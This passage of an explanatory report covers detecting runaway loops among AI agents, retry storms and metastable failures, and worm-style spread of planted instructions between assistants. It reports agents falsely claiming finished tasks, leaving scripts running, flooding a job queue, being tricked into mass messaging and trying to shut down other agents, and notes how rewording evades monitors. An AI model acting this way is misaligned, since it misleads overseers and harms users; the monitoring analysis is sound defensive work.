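A turn limit can produce false positives like those of the Received count. Two agents may need 60 turns to plan a complicated delivery but only six to handle a simple order. A single limit will either interrupt the planning or let a loop in the simple order run ten times as long as necessary. The operator can set a separate limit for each kind of task, based on the lengths of past conversations that ended well.

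A turn limit also has gaps. The count restarts when an agent opens a new conversation, just as it does when Ben's replies carry new headers. The limit would not have counted Ash's scripts, because they kept running after Ash had finished its turn. And if each message goes to two agents that both reply, a limit of 20 steps still allows about a million messages at the last step alone. An operator can cap the total by giving the first message an allowance of, say, 100 messages, which its replies and all replies to those must share.

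### Similarity of meaning

Software can also compare what messages mean. An embedding model turns each text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors *a* and *b*, (*a*·*b*)/(|*a*||*b*|), which is 1 if they point the same way and near 0 if the texts have little to do with each other. A monitor can compare each message with the last ten from the same agent and raise an alarm if the similarity stays high for several turns. Comparing a message with the one it answers would be less useful, because any good answer resembles its question.

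Some evidence suggests that loops between language models become repetitive. *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (2025) describes an experiment where two models answered each other, starting from a variety of opening sentences. Many of the conversations became repetitive after some steps, and both models then kept producing similar text. But the models had no instructions and no shared memory, and the experiment cut off every output at 50 tokens, often in the middle of a sentence. Longer outputs might change the pattern. Ash and Flux, which had instructions, memory and tools, moved from a general question to designing a protocol, and a similarity alarm could well have missed their exchange.

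The same study suggests training models with novelty measures or penalties for repetition. This might help a conversation move forward. It might also leave two agents in a pointless exchange whose wording keeps changing, which would remove the repetition that a similarity alarm relies on.

False positives come from naturally repetitive work. An agent that confirms 200 shipments writes nearly the same message 200 times. In a negotiation, "I can offer $410" and "I can offer $420" have very similar vectors even though the second offer may settle the deal.

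### Turns without progress

A monitor can detect a loop between two automatic correspondents by tracking the task instead of the text of their messages. The operator lists the facts that define how far the task has progressed. For a delivery, these might be the date, the address, the price and whether the buyer has approved. The monitor counts the turns since any of these facts last changed, such as the price moving from $410 to $420, and raises an alarm when the count reaches a limit. Messages that only reword a promise to wait add to the count.

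If two agents keep undoing each other's edits, the state of the task changes at every turn, so the count keeps resetting. The monitor should record every earlier state and reset the count only when it finds a state that has not occurred before. A document that alternates between two versions will then soon trigger the alarm.

Whether this works depends on which facts the monitor checks. Ash's scripts wrote a new time into a file at every check, so a monitor that counted any changed file as progress would have recorded progress indefinitely. The agent that kept answering old emails added a new message to its sent folder each time, although the number of people waiting for an answer did not fall. The protocol that Ash and Flux wrote was new, and only a comparison with what someone had requested would have shown that it was unnecessary. Open-ended conversation may have no task to measure.

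The monitor also has to read these facts from the underlying system. Several agents in *Agents of Chaos* reported finishing tasks that they had not finished. Ash, for instance, claimed to have deleted an email that its owner could still see in the mailbox.

False alarms are likely whenever agents do useful work before any fact changes, such as comparing ten suppliers before choosing one or checking every few minutes for a person's approval. Recording each supplier examined as a fact prevents false alarms during the comparison. An agent waiting for approval can avoid them by sending no messages until the approval arrives.

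### Labels that count automatic steps

Moore's rule that programs should not answer automatic messages would stop every loop between agents that obeyed it, but it would also stop all their useful work together. A more suitable label would contain a number, starting at 0 for a message written by a person and increasing by one with each automatic reply. Unlike the Received count, this number would carry over from each message to its reply. Agents could then work together until it reached a limit. In Ben's loop, it would reach 100 after about 17 minutes.

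Such a label could also have prevented the false alarm that led to the Discord experiment, because the number would have reset to 0 each time the user prompted the agents. For the same reason, a person who absent-mindedly types "go on" every few minutes can keep a useless exchange below the limit.

Scheduled jobs are harder to label. The software behind Ash and Flux can wake an agent at set times, and the agent may then read a channel and answer what it finds. If the software labels this answer as the start of a new exchange because a timer prompted it, the number goes back to 0 at every turn and the loop stays hidden. The software has to base the number on the message the agent read, regardless of what woke the agent.

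Experience with CDN-Loop suggests that a label would fail if any platform along the way removed it or a dishonest sender reset it. A label also doesn't help if the model misreads it. Flux mistook its own posts for another agent's even though they were tagged with its user ID. Ordinary software should therefore check the label before the model sees the message. That software can also count the agent's replies to each correspondent, which gives the operator some protection when the other side sends no label.

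## Retry storms and overload that outlasts its cause

Ben's mail program and the support desk's software kept each other busy by replying to each other. Programs that never exchange a message can also keep each other busy if they all depend on one server and it becomes too slow. Each program waits, gives up and sends its request again, and the repeated requests keep the server slow for all of them. This is a retry storm, and it can continue for hours after the event that first slowed the server.

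It makes sense for each program to retry a failed request. Networks lose requests and machines restart, so a second attempt often succeeds. But if the first attempt failed because the server was overloaded, the second adds to the overload.

### From a short spike to a lasting overload

Suppose a server can handle 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 700. Each caller waits two seconds for an answer, then tries again, and gives up after three attempts. The server handles requests in order of arrival, including those whose callers have stopped waiting.

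One day demand jumps to 1,500 requests a second, so the queue grows by 500 a second. If the jump lasts three seconds, the queue reaches 1,500 requests, and the last of them waits 1.5 seconds, which is short enough. Demand then returns to 700, which leaves the server with spare capacity of 300 requests a second, and the queue is gone five seconds later.

If the jump lasts five seconds, the queue reaches 2,000 requests after four, and anyone who sends a new one will wait more than two seconds. Two seconds later these callers begin to time out and retry. Demand has already returned to 700 requests a second, but 1,500 retries arrive within a second. They lengthen the queue, so later requests time out as well. Before long every request fails three times, and 700 requests a second have become 2,100 attempts. The server still handles 1,000 of them a second, but each answer arrives after its caller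 has stopped waiting.

Engineers call this a metastable failure. Nathan Bronson and colleagues described the idea in 2021, using simplified versions of failures at Facebook, and *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) extended it. In their terms, the server was in a vulnerable state at 700 requests a second, meaning that it ran well but a large enough shock could make it fail. The five-second jump was the trigger. The retries were work amplification, the extra work a system creates when it reacts to delay or failure. Offered load, all the work sent to the server including repeats, tripled to 2,100 requests a second. Goodput, the useful work completed in time, fell to zero.

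The queue can shrink only if fewer than 1,000 attempts arrive each second, which at three attempts per request means fewer than about 333 requests. The operator must therefore turn away more than half of the usual 700, although the server could handle all of them the day before. Once the queue is short enough for answers to arrive in time, the retries stop and the load can return to 700. The same server under the same demand can therefore be either healthy or useless, depending on its recent history.

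Huang and colleagues generalize this calculation by dividing the server's normal capacity by the largest possible amplification. They prove that a system whose ordinary load stays below the result can never suffer a metastable failure. No load is safe if callers can retry without limit, because the amplification then has no maximum.

Few operators stay below that line, because doing so would leave two thirds of this server's capacity idle. Bronson and colleagues pointed out that companies choose the vulnerable state for its efficiency. A database that can answer 300 requests a second can support 3,000 if a cache of recent answers handles 90% of them. But if the cache restarts empty, all 3,000 go to the database. The lookups time out, so they put nothing into the cache, and the database remains overloaded even if callers never retry.

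### How often it happens

Bronson and colleagues said the pattern was common but gave no figures. Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 metastable failures, including four each at AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' errors, such as faulty settings or software updates, were among the triggers in about 45% of cases, and load spikes in about 35%. The outages most often lasted 4 to 10 hours, and one at IBM lasted over three days.

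These numbers cover only severe failures at companies that publish reports. The reports varied in detail, and Huang and colleagues marked several cases as only plausible. Still, they attribute at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade to this mechanism. One case is also consistent with the idea of a safe load. A database cluster running at 10% to 30% of its capacity recovered by itself as soon as the trigger ended, despite heavy amplification.

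AWS's report on its outage of 20 October 2025 describes overload that outlasted its cause by about three hours. A software fault had left DynamoDB, a database service, without a working internet address in the Northern Virginia region. During the outage, a system that keeps leases on the physical servers behind AWS's rented machines lost many of those leases. When engineers restored the address at about 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, the system tried to renew them, but there were so many that leases timed out before it could finish, and each failure added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established recovery procedure. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting selected machines, which cleared the queues, and the system had its leases back by 5:28 a.m.

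### Predicting recovery, and a dispute about the cause

AWS's engineers needed some trial and error to recover, and a better theory could tell them in advance how far to cut the load. In *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems*, Alvaro, Isaacs and colleagues (2025) simulated a server that handled 10 requests a second and normally received 9.5. Callers waited nine seconds for a reply and retried up to three times. Demand rose to 20 requests a second for 200 seconds, then returned to normal. The spike filled the queue with about 100 requests, which the spare capacity of 0.5 a second should have cleared in about 200 seconds, but the queue was still full after 600 seconds.

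The paper's model of this server tracks the number of requests in the system and the number of failed requests whose callers are waiting to retry. For each combination, it shows the most likely next change. When both numbers are small, they tend to shrink. Beyond a critical queue length, which the paper puts somewhere between 65 and 100 requests in this example, both tend to grow. One would expect the threshold to be about there, because the server takes nine seconds to handle 90 requests, which is as long as callers wait.

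In the simulation, cutting demand from 9.5 to 8 requests a second was enough for a quick recovery. Three retries make four attempts per request, so the calculation by Huang and colleagues would give a limit of 2.5 requests a second. Both figures can be right, because the lower one guarantees safety even if every attempt fails. Many attempts in the simulation probably still succeeded, since a queue of 100 takes only a second longer to clear than callers will wait. An operator who relies on the worst case alone might therefore turn away far more requests than necessary.

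Alvaro and colleagues also treat the failure as very long-lasting, whereas Huang and colleagues call it permanent. A chance lull can let the system recover, and the model estimates how long this will take. The model needs calibration with simulation data and leaves out much of what a real system does, so Alvaro and colleagues still check its predictions with simulations. Several of them work at AWS, and they report that models of at most three servers reproduced many of the problems they saw in practice.

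Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, object to defining these failures as overload, which they compare to treating a fever instead of the virus. In their account, the underlying fault is a circle of components that each try to stabilise themselves and so destabilise the next. For example, callers retry to get their answers, which floods the server, and the server then spends its time on repeats of requests it has already served.

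They propose that the server keep retries in a separate queue and handle first attempts before them. In the example of a server that can handle 1,000 requests a second, the 700 new requests arriving each second would be answered in time and so would cause no further retries. The server would use its remaining capacity of 300 requests a second to work through the backlog, and the operator would not have to turn anyone away.

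Their objection also affects what to measure. Farahbakhsh and colleagues studied a failure at a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users, in which the number of active servers repeatedly rose and fell. A monitor that looks only for high delay and low goodput, the usual signs of a metastable failure, can miss a case like this.

### What to measure

The example gives four indicators of a retry storm. The table compares an ordinary day, the storm after the spike has ended, and a genuine surge in which 2,100 different requests arrive each second. In the surge, the server immediately rejects any requests it cannot handle, and nobody retries.

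| Per second | Ordinary day | Retry storm | Genuine surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts | 700 | 700 | 2,100 |
| Retries | 0 | 1,400 | 0 |
| Offered load | 700 | 2,100 | 2,100 |
| Requests handled | 700 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Goodput | 700 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Goodput / offered load | 1 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Retries / first attempts | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Total traffic is the same in the storm and the surge. Monitoring it can also miss a metastable failure, because such a failure doesn't always raise the number of requests. In one of Spotify's outages, the software wrote extra log entries for every request that timed out, so each request took more work. At Twitter, a long queue filled the server's memory, so the server spent more time clearing memory and the queue grew longer.

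**Goodput divided by offered load** is the most direct indicator, but the server can't measure goodput unless it knows the callers' deadlines. During the storm, it handles 1,000 requests a second, 43% more than on an ordinary day, and may report no errors even though every answer arrives too late. The operator can count goodput from the callers' records, or have each caller send its deadline with the request so that the server can count the answers it sends in time. Knowing the deadlines also lets the server discard expired requests, which avoids much of the wasted work.

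The ratio of retries to first attempts shows how much work the system is creating for itself. The server's spare capacity determines the danger threshold. With a capacity of 1,000 requests a second and an ordinary load of 700, the server can absorb 300 retries a second, or 0.43 for each ordinary request. Above that ratio, the queue keeps growing even if the trigger ends immediately. How far below the threshold to set the alarm depends on how many false alarms the operator can tolerate. Measuring the ratio requires a label on each retry, and the ratio stays at zero in failures that do not involve retries, such as the empty cache.

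Queue age, which is how long the oldest request in the queue has been waiting, can give an earlier warning. In the example it shows the danger before the first retry arrives, because a request waits two seconds before its caller retries it. The operator can compare queue age directly with the callers' time limit, but needs to know the server's speed to interpret queue length. However, requests often wait in several places, including on the callers' own machines, and an operator sees only the queues it runs.

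The last indicator is failure to recover after the trigger ends. The expected recovery time is the backlog divided by the spare capacity. After the shorter spike, this was 1,500 / 300, or five seconds. If the backlog has not shrunk after several times the expected recovery time, something is sustaining it. This is the best evidence of a metastable failure, but it comes late and is only useful if the operator knows that demand is back to normal. The operator can tell by counting first attempts separately, because total traffic includes retries and stays high.

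The branching ratio described earlier would not reveal the storm. Of every 2,100 attempts, 1,400 directly cause another one, so *n* is only 0.67. Every chain ends after three attempts, and the retries would die out within seconds if no new requests arrived. The overload lasts because new requests keep arriving and fail in congestion caused by other callers' requests. A trace identifier links a retry to its own first attempt, but nothing links it to the other callers' requests that delayed it.

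### Backoff and retry budgets

Engineers commonly use exponential backoff, which makes callers wait before retrying and doubles the wait after each failure. They also add a random delay so that callers that failed at the same time do not all retry at once.

In the example, the five-second spike would do no lasting harm if each caller waited a random time of up to 20 seconds before its first retry. About 2,700 requests would time out while the queue was too long. Their retries, spread over about 20 seconds, would add at most about 140 requests a second, which is less than the server's spare capacity of 300. If every caller instead waited a fixed ten seconds, the same burst of 1,500 retries would still arrive, ten seconds later.

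Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that exponential backoff ended the storm in their simulation, where callers never stop retrying. If callers make a fixed number of attempts, backoff helps the system survive a larger trigger but does not reduce the long-run load once a storm has taken hold. With 700 new requests a second and three attempts each, that load is still 2,100 attempts a second, however far apart the attempts are.

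Backoff makes the signal harder to read because it flattens traffic spikes and can delay a retry into a different minute from its first attempt. Dividing this minute's retries by this minute's first attempts therefore gives a ratio that is too low while trouble is building and too high afterwards. Operators can avoid this error by matching each retry to its original request and waiting until the retries have had time to arrive. Retries that callers are still waiting to send also don't appear in the server's records, so the server can seem to be recovering just before they arrive.

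A retry budget limits the total number of retries instead of their timing. It might allow a caller one retry for every ten first attempts. Offered load in the example then cannot exceed 770, and the server recovers from any spike once the spike ends. The drawback is that fewer requests survive a brief fault. If a network problem destroys 30% of requests, the budget covers a second attempt for only a third of those lost.

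Such a budget caps the ratio of retries to first attempts at 0.1, however bad the failure is, so the operator has to count the retries that the budget refused or measure the share of first attempts that failed.

Retry budgets matter more when several layers of software retry independently. An agent's tool may repeat a request to a service, the framework that runs the agent may repeat the tool call, and the language model may start the whole step again. Three attempts at each of these levels can turn one task into 27 requests. With a 10% budget at every level, the total number of requests is at most about 1.33 times the original. But a language model can accidentally get around a budget by rewording its request or trying another tool, because ordinary software will count that as a new first attempt. A budget for the whole task would include these attempts.

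### Agents competing for a queue

Agents can also write programs that retry on their behalf. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents managed job queues for a system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they quickly set up background programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

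That is about one accepted job for every 20,500 requests. A single program sending 30 requests a second makes 108,000 an hour, so 22 of them would reach the total in about an hour. A few agents can therefore produce a volume of requests that would once have required a large number of users.

The ratio alone does not show how much harm the flood did. If the system had room for only 117 jobs, it did all the useful work it could, and the rest was wasted effort. If it had room for 1,000, the flood may have kept the agents from getting most of their jobs accepted. Anthropic gives neither the capacity nor the length of that run. An operator would want to compare accepted jobs with the number the system accepts under light load.

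It is also unclear how much the agents drove one another to make more requests. Anthropic presents the result as an example of similar agents making similar decisions, which would be correlated behaviour. Feedback could also have played a part, since an agent whose request is crowded out has a reason to ask more often. One could test this by adding capacity during a run and seeing whether the requests subside. A background program without a stopping condition would keep asking even with spare capacity, just as the scripts that Ash left running in *Agents of Chaos* kept checking their file.

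Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules, but cautions that its success would depend on the agents' prompts, their motivations and how readily the underlying model cooperates. The system could also give each agent a time to retry and ignore any request it sends before then. That would work whether or not the agents cooperate, provided that ignoring a request uses very few resources. The same need arises when the limited capacity is human, such as when agents resubmit work to human reviewers.

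### The accounting agent

A single agent can create a lot of work for itself without any competition. Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (2026) recounts a case from *AI risk and resilience* (2026), a report by Mandiant, Google Cloud's security business. An accounting agent entered a loop, with no attacker involved, and made more than 15,000 expensive API calls in under an hour. It ran up about $50,000 in charges and disrupted live business transactions.

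Churchill (2026), in *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill*, gives more detail, which he also credits to the Mandiant report. The agent was reconciling irregularities in a financial company's ledger when it came across a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent repeatedly tried to correct the problem. Churchill writes for a company that runs its own agents and advocates strict limits on them, so his account of the cause deserves some caution.

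If this account is right, the failure was different from a retry storm. The value was still corrupted at every attempt, so the trigger never went away, and neither spacing out the attempts nor waiting for the system to recover would have helped. Four or five calls a second is also very little traffic for a large API provider. Since the provider charged for the calls, it probably answered most of them, and its own figures may have shown only successful requests.

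The goodput ratio still works here if the operator counts finished tasks instead of answered calls. The agent made 15,000 calls and, according to Churchill, did not repair the record. Counting attempts per record would have exposed the loop within seconds, while the bill would probably have come too late.

Churchill recommends checking a spending limit and a call-rate limit before every paid action, so that the agent stops and a person takes over when a limit is reached. A rate limit alone could also stop an agent that has thousands of records to process at the end of the month, but a limit of five attempts per record would let that agent continue. The reported figures imply a cost of roughly $3.30 a call, so the five-attempt limit would have stopped the accounting agent's loop at a cost of less than $20.

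## Spread from one machine or agent to the next

Unlike a retry storm, which involves only programs that already depend on the overloaded server, a computer worm keeps spreading to new machines. It breaks into a computer through a software flaw and runs a copy of itself there, without anyone having to open a file. The copy then searches for more computers to infect. Instructions written for language models can spread in a similar way if an agent reads them, stores them and copies them into something that another agent reads. The people who defended the internet against worms also had no price to watch, so they had to work from counts.

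### Why a worm grows fast and then slows down

The simplest worms try internet addresses at random, out of about 4.3 billion. The Slammer worm of January 2003 infected at least 75,000 machines. *Slammer Worm Dissection* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that early on, each infected machine tried about 4,000 addresses a second. At that rate, it would find a new machine to infect about every 14 seconds. Each newly infected machine starts searching too, so new infections rise in proportion to existing ones and growth is exponential. These figures imply a doubling time of about 10 seconds. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003), by the same researchers, gives a measured doubling time of 8.5 seconds.

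Growth slows once many of the machines that the worm finds are already infected. If *i* is the infected share of vulnerable machines, only a share 1 − *i* of the finds are new, so

d*i*/d*t* = *K* *i* (1 − *i*)

where *K* is the number of victims each infected machine finds per unit of time at the start. The solution is an S-shaped logistic curve. It is almost exponential at first, steepest when half the machines are infected, and then levels off. Slammer slowed down even earlier because its copies competed for the same network connections. After about three minutes they were making more than 55 million attempts a second, and many networks could carry no more.

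Code Red was much slower when it spread in July 2001. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown counted more than 359,000 machines infected in less than 14 hours, with about 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. They fitted a logistic curve with *K* = 1.6 an hour, which implies an early doubling time of about 26 minutes. *Slammer Worm Dissection* gives 37 minutes. On the fitted curve, Code Red had infected about 600 machines by noon (UTC), 14,000 by two o'clock, 180,000 by four and 346,000 by six.

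Someone who noticed Code Red at noon had four hours before it reached half of its eventual victims. Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes. Many sites began blocking its traffic within an hour, which is quick for people. Slammer was also unusually easy to block, because its messages were recognisable and used a channel that few important services needed. The blocking relieved the networks but did not limit the spread, because almost every vulnerable machine was already infected. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver had warned of fast worms in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* (2002), the year before Slammer.

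### A limit on new contacts

Most computers mainly contact machines they have contacted before, while a worm that searches at random keeps contacting new ones. Williamson's throttle therefore limits how quickly a computer can contact new machines.

Suppose a throttle limits every computer to contacting one new machine a second and queues any further requests. The Code Red worm made about 11 attempts a second, so it would have spread 11 times more slowly, and its doubling time would have risen from 37 minutes to almost 7 hours. The Slammer worm's doubling time would have risen from 8.5 seconds to more than 9 hours. But the throttle works only if nearly every machine has it. If half of them lacked it, Slammer would still have doubled about every 17 seconds among the unthrottled machines.

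A long queue can also trigger an alarm. If the limit is 100 waiting requests, a computer infected by Code Red would set off the alarm after 10 seconds. About ten attempts would have got through by then, and the chance that any of them found a victim is less than one in a thousand. A web page with items from 20 unfamiliar machines would load slowly but not set off the alarm. Mail servers and the programs that index the web contact new machines all day, so they would cause false alarms unless the administrator gave them a higher limit.

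A worm that makes one attempt every two seconds never builds up a queue. At that pace, Slammer would have doubled about every 19 hours. It would still have grown nearly 500-fold in a week, but people would have had time to respond.

### A running test of failed contacts

The threshold random walk detects worms from the outcome of each contact. A worm that picks addresses at random usually fails to connect, because most of those addresses lead nowhere. Each time a computer tries to contact a new machine, the detector divides the probability that an infected computer would get that result by the probability that a healthy one would. It multiplies these ratios as results arrive, and stops when the product *L* is high enough to raise an alarm or low enough to clear the computer. Statisticians call this a sequential likelihood-ratio test.

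For example, suppose 10% of a healthy computer's new contacts fail, compared with 70% of an infected computer's. A failure multiplies *L* by 0.7/0.1 = 7, and a success multiplies it by 0.3/0.9 = 1/3. If the administrator wants to catch 99% of infected computers and accepts false alarms in 1% of tests on healthy ones, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01 = 99 and the lower one is 0.01/0.99, or about 0.01.

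| New contact | Result | *L* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | failure | 7 |
| 2 | failure | 49 |
| 3 | success | 16.3 |
| 4 | failure | 114 |

The fourth contact takes *L* past 99 and raises the alarm. Five successes in a row would have brought *L* down to 1/243 and cleared the computer. The logarithm of *L* goes up a step with each failure and down a step with each success, which is why the method is called a "random walk".

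Under these assumptions, an infected computer needs about five contacts on average to set off the alarm. Code Red would have made them in half a second, though the detector also has to wait to see whether each one fails. A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a large organisation, because 10,000 healthy computers that each complete one test a day could produce 100 false alarms. Reducing the rate 10,000-fold, to one in a million, only raises the average from about 5 contacts to about 14. But the calculation assumes that one failure does not make the next more likely, and a computer with an outdated list of addresses will fail many times in a row without being infected.

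Slammer sent a single packet to each address and never waited for a reply, so there was no connection to fail. The detector would have had to count unanswered packets as failures instead. A worm that takes its targets from the victim's own address book is even harder to catch, because nearly all its contacts succeed and the infected computer passes the test.

### A steady rate of growth

Zou and colleagues' trend detection monitors the whole outbreak instead of individual machines, and raises an alarm when the number of suspicious contacts grows by a steady factor from one interval to the next. A random fluctuation may double the count once, but is unlikely to multiply it by the same factor several times in a row.

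Unused internet addresses are a good place to count infected machines, because nobody has an ordinary reason to contact them. Moore, Shannon and Brown monitored a block containing 1/256 of all addresses. A machine infected by Code Red would reach a block of that size about every 23 seconds. Before the outbreak, between 100 and 600 machines contacted the block in any two-hour period. On the fitted curve, Code Red had infected about 600 machines at noon, 1,020 at 12:20, 1,730 at 12:40 and 2,900 at one o'clock, growing by a factor of about 1.7 every 20 minutes. An alarm after these four readings would have come when fewer than 1% of the eventual victims were infected, three hours before the worm reached half of them.

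Slammer would have covered the same range in about 20 seconds and reached half its victims about 40 seconds later, so only an automatic response could have used that warning. Errors in Slammer's code also kept many of its copies from trying the monitored addresses, so the researchers could not count infected machines accurately in the first minutes.

False alarms are likely when the count includes ordinary activity. The concert enquiries described at the beginning doubled every hour, just as the runaway messages did, and word of mouth can sustain steady growth for some time. Monitoring unused addresses avoids most of this problem because few people have a reason to contact them.

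### The same text in many places

The content prevalence method detects the same content going from many senders to many receivers, without measuring growth. A newsletter goes from one sender to many receivers, and a tax form goes from many senders to one office. A worm's content has many senders and many receivers because each receiver becomes a sender.

Suppose an alarm goes off only when the same text has 20 senders and 20 receivers. A worm that starts on one machine reaches 20 after a little over four doublings. That takes about 37 seconds for Slammer and 2.7 hours for Code Red, which doubled every 37 minutes. If the monitor covers only one machine in a hundred, the worm has to reach about 2,000 machines before the monitor sees 20, which takes Slammer about a minute and a half.

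Slammer suited this method because every copy sent the same 376 bytes. The method fails if the content changes at every step, because each version then has only one sender. False alarms come from content that people legitimately repeat, such as legal disclaimers and software updates. How much harm they do depends on the response. *Slammer Worm Dissection* warns that if the worm had used the same channel as ordinary web traffic, blocking that channel could have done more harm than the worm.

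### Measured spread among AI agents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) measured how a planted instruction spread between personal assistants that could not contact one another. Simulated users exchanged files during ordinary work and asked their assistants to read and write them. An assistant counted as infected if its memory held the attacker's goal. In workflows with 3 to 12 assistants, one poisoned file infected on average 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna and 98% of those running on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In these experiments, an outside service run by the attacker restored the text at each step, so the results are weaker evidence of how far an instruction would spread on its own.

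In larger simulations with 30 assistants and three poisoned files, the instruction infected between 60% and 100% of the assistants. The number infected grew roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps. Each assistant infected early on infected 1.3 to 2.1 others on average, and a branching ratio above 1 would normally produce exponential growth, but the assistants had to wait for a user to hand them an infected file. Only 18% to 55% of reads by clean assistants involved such a file, though assistants that read one adopted the goal in 69% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. The small population may also have hidden some exponential growth, because going from 3 infected assistants to 30 takes little more than three doublings.

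*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied how instructions spread between agents that exchanged messages directly. After an infected agent met a clean one, the conversation history was gone by the next session, so the new agent could pass the instruction on only if it had saved it in its files. If *p* is the share of meetings that led to infection, an instruction tends to spread when each infected agent meets more than 1/*p* others. For instructions to carry out a particular action, *p* was about 55% when the spreading agent kept them in the file that defines its standing goals, so two meetings per infected agent would be enough. Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to the agents' own instructions reduced *p* almost to zero.

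Resistance also differed sharply between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to spread any of the action instructions, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. A test on one model can therefore be a poor guide to how an instruction would spread through a population of agents running different models.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Papadopoulos and colleagues found several attempts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but none spread very successfully. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) reports OpenAI's September 2026 disclosure that agents in its simulations had copied self-replicating instructions into their own emails and files, with no effect outside the simulations. *A security researcher built a self-spreading worm that hides inside Word docs* (Joos, 2026) reports that Håkon Måløy showed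 Microsoft's Copilot, a product already on sale, could copy hidden instructions from one Word document into the next. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, but two attempted fixes failed. The demonstration does not provide a rate of spread.

### Which signals carry over

The limit on new contacts doesn't transfer well to AI agents. The files in *Share-Borne AI Virus* spread between people who were going to exchange files anyway, so the spread required no new contacts. In one case from *Agents of Chaos*, someone posing as the owner of the agent Ash convinced it of a made-up emergency, and Ash sent urgent messages to its entire list of existing contacts. A limit on how many different recipients an agent may write to in an hour would have caught this burst, but not the slow exchange of files. In the file experiments, 96% to 100% of infected assistants also sent files to the attacker's service,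 which was a new contact. An operator could notice many assistants starting to use the same unfamiliar address, or allow only approved ones. This sign would be absent if the instructions spread without such a service.

When files always reach their readers, nothing closely corresponds to a failed contact, but the sequential test can use other evidence. *Share-Borne AI Virus* describes a classifier that checks whether an instruction in an assistant's memory seems to come from someone other than its user. It flagged every infected memory from the main experiments and 4 of 24 harmless ones that resembled instructions. A false-positive rate of 17% is too high to raise an alarm on every flag, and with only 24 examples the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 36%. Suppose the classifier flags 95% of infected memories and 1 in 6 harmless ones. Each flag then multiplies *L* by 5.7, and three flags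 in a row bring it to 185, above the threshold of 99. If the errors were independent, a healthy assistant would produce three flags in a row about once in 200 tries. The errors may not be independent, since a user who often forwards a colleague's instructions will cause the same false positive repeatedly.

Trend detection would have missed the larger file outbreaks. With one new infection every two time steps, it takes 10 steps to go from 5 infected assistants to 10 and another 20 to reach 20, so the growth rate keeps falling. Some chains of infection paused for more than 20 steps and then resumed when someone opened an old file. Decoys, the equivalent of unused addresses, would also have detected nothing unless users had a reason to share files with them.

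Content prevalence looks more promising, at least for instructions that agents copy word for word. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that rewording often weakened or distorted the original message, and that the instructions that best kept their content over many steps were mostly copied exactly. *AgentWorm* (2026) reports that reworded copies are harder to detect by exact matching but degrade, which limits how far they spread. An attacker who wants a precise instruction to travel far may therefore have to leave repeated text for a monitor to find. But in some chains in *Mind Viruses*, the message changed beyond recognition while the infection rate stayed the same. Even comparing meanings could fail to link the later messages in such a chain to the original, because they are about something else.

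Agents can also repeat text for good reasons. In *Agents of Chaos*, an agent named Doug learned how to download research papers and taught another agent, Mira, to do the same. If Mira had taught ten more, a monitor would have seen the same instructions spreading from agent to agent. Correlated behaviour can produce nearly identical texts too. The operator can distinguish this from spread by checking whether each sender received the text before sending it. This check requires records of what agents read as well as what they send, and it does not show whether the instructions are harmful.

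Doug used a simple version of content prevalence when he noticed that a researcher had made the same suspicious request to him and to Mira. He warned Mira, and they agreed on a more cautious policy, all without being told to. Reports from agents that refuse a request could give an operator early warning, especially if the agents run on different models and some refuse what others accept.

A monitor that reads only messages can miss instructions stored elsewhere. An agent named Ash helped a user write a "constitution" in an online document, and the user later added harmful instructions to it. Ash then tried to shut down other agents and sent them the document. The document was harmless when first written, so a monitor has to check the current version each time an agent reads it.

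An assistant whose memory has been cleared can pick up the instruction again from an old file, just as a computer restarted to remove Code Red often caught the worm again before its owner had installed the fix. In one run of *Share-Borne AI Virus*, a single file and the infections that followed from it accounted for 22 of 30 infections over 41 time steps. Across the larger simulations, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most prolific 20% caused 69% of the transmissions. Screening the most widely read files first would therefore cover much of the spread with modest effort. If a cleaned assistant becomes infected again, the operator can use the reinfection to find a file that the screening missed.

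All of this assumes that the operator knows how its agents can reach one another. Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, examined public software for testing agents and found that one widely available setup let supposedly separate test environments exchange data over a shared network. They also gave agents unsafe plans that another model had begun, and the agents carried out harmful acts in 40% to 95% of these cases, compared with 0% to 5% on normal tasks. The researchers supplied the plans and did not observe harmful behavior spreading between agents on its own, but the results suggest that agents may readily continue harmful plans even if they almost never start them.

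## Agents that copy one another's choices

Agents can also influence one another without passing on instructions, by seeing what others have chosen. Suppose 1,000 buying agents each place one order a day, and a website shows them how many orders each of 50 suppliers has received. If more and more agents pick the supplier with the most orders, that supplier runs out of stock and the other 49 lose their customers. This shift can't be detected from the total, which stays at 1,000 orders a day, or from the branching ratio, because every agent would have placed an order anyway.

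In herding, agents react to what others chose. Correlated behaviour can produce the same rush to one supplier if the agents share a model that happens to prefer it. Hiding the suppliers' order counts from the agents would stop herding, but preventing a rush caused by a shared preference would require giving the agents different models or instructions.

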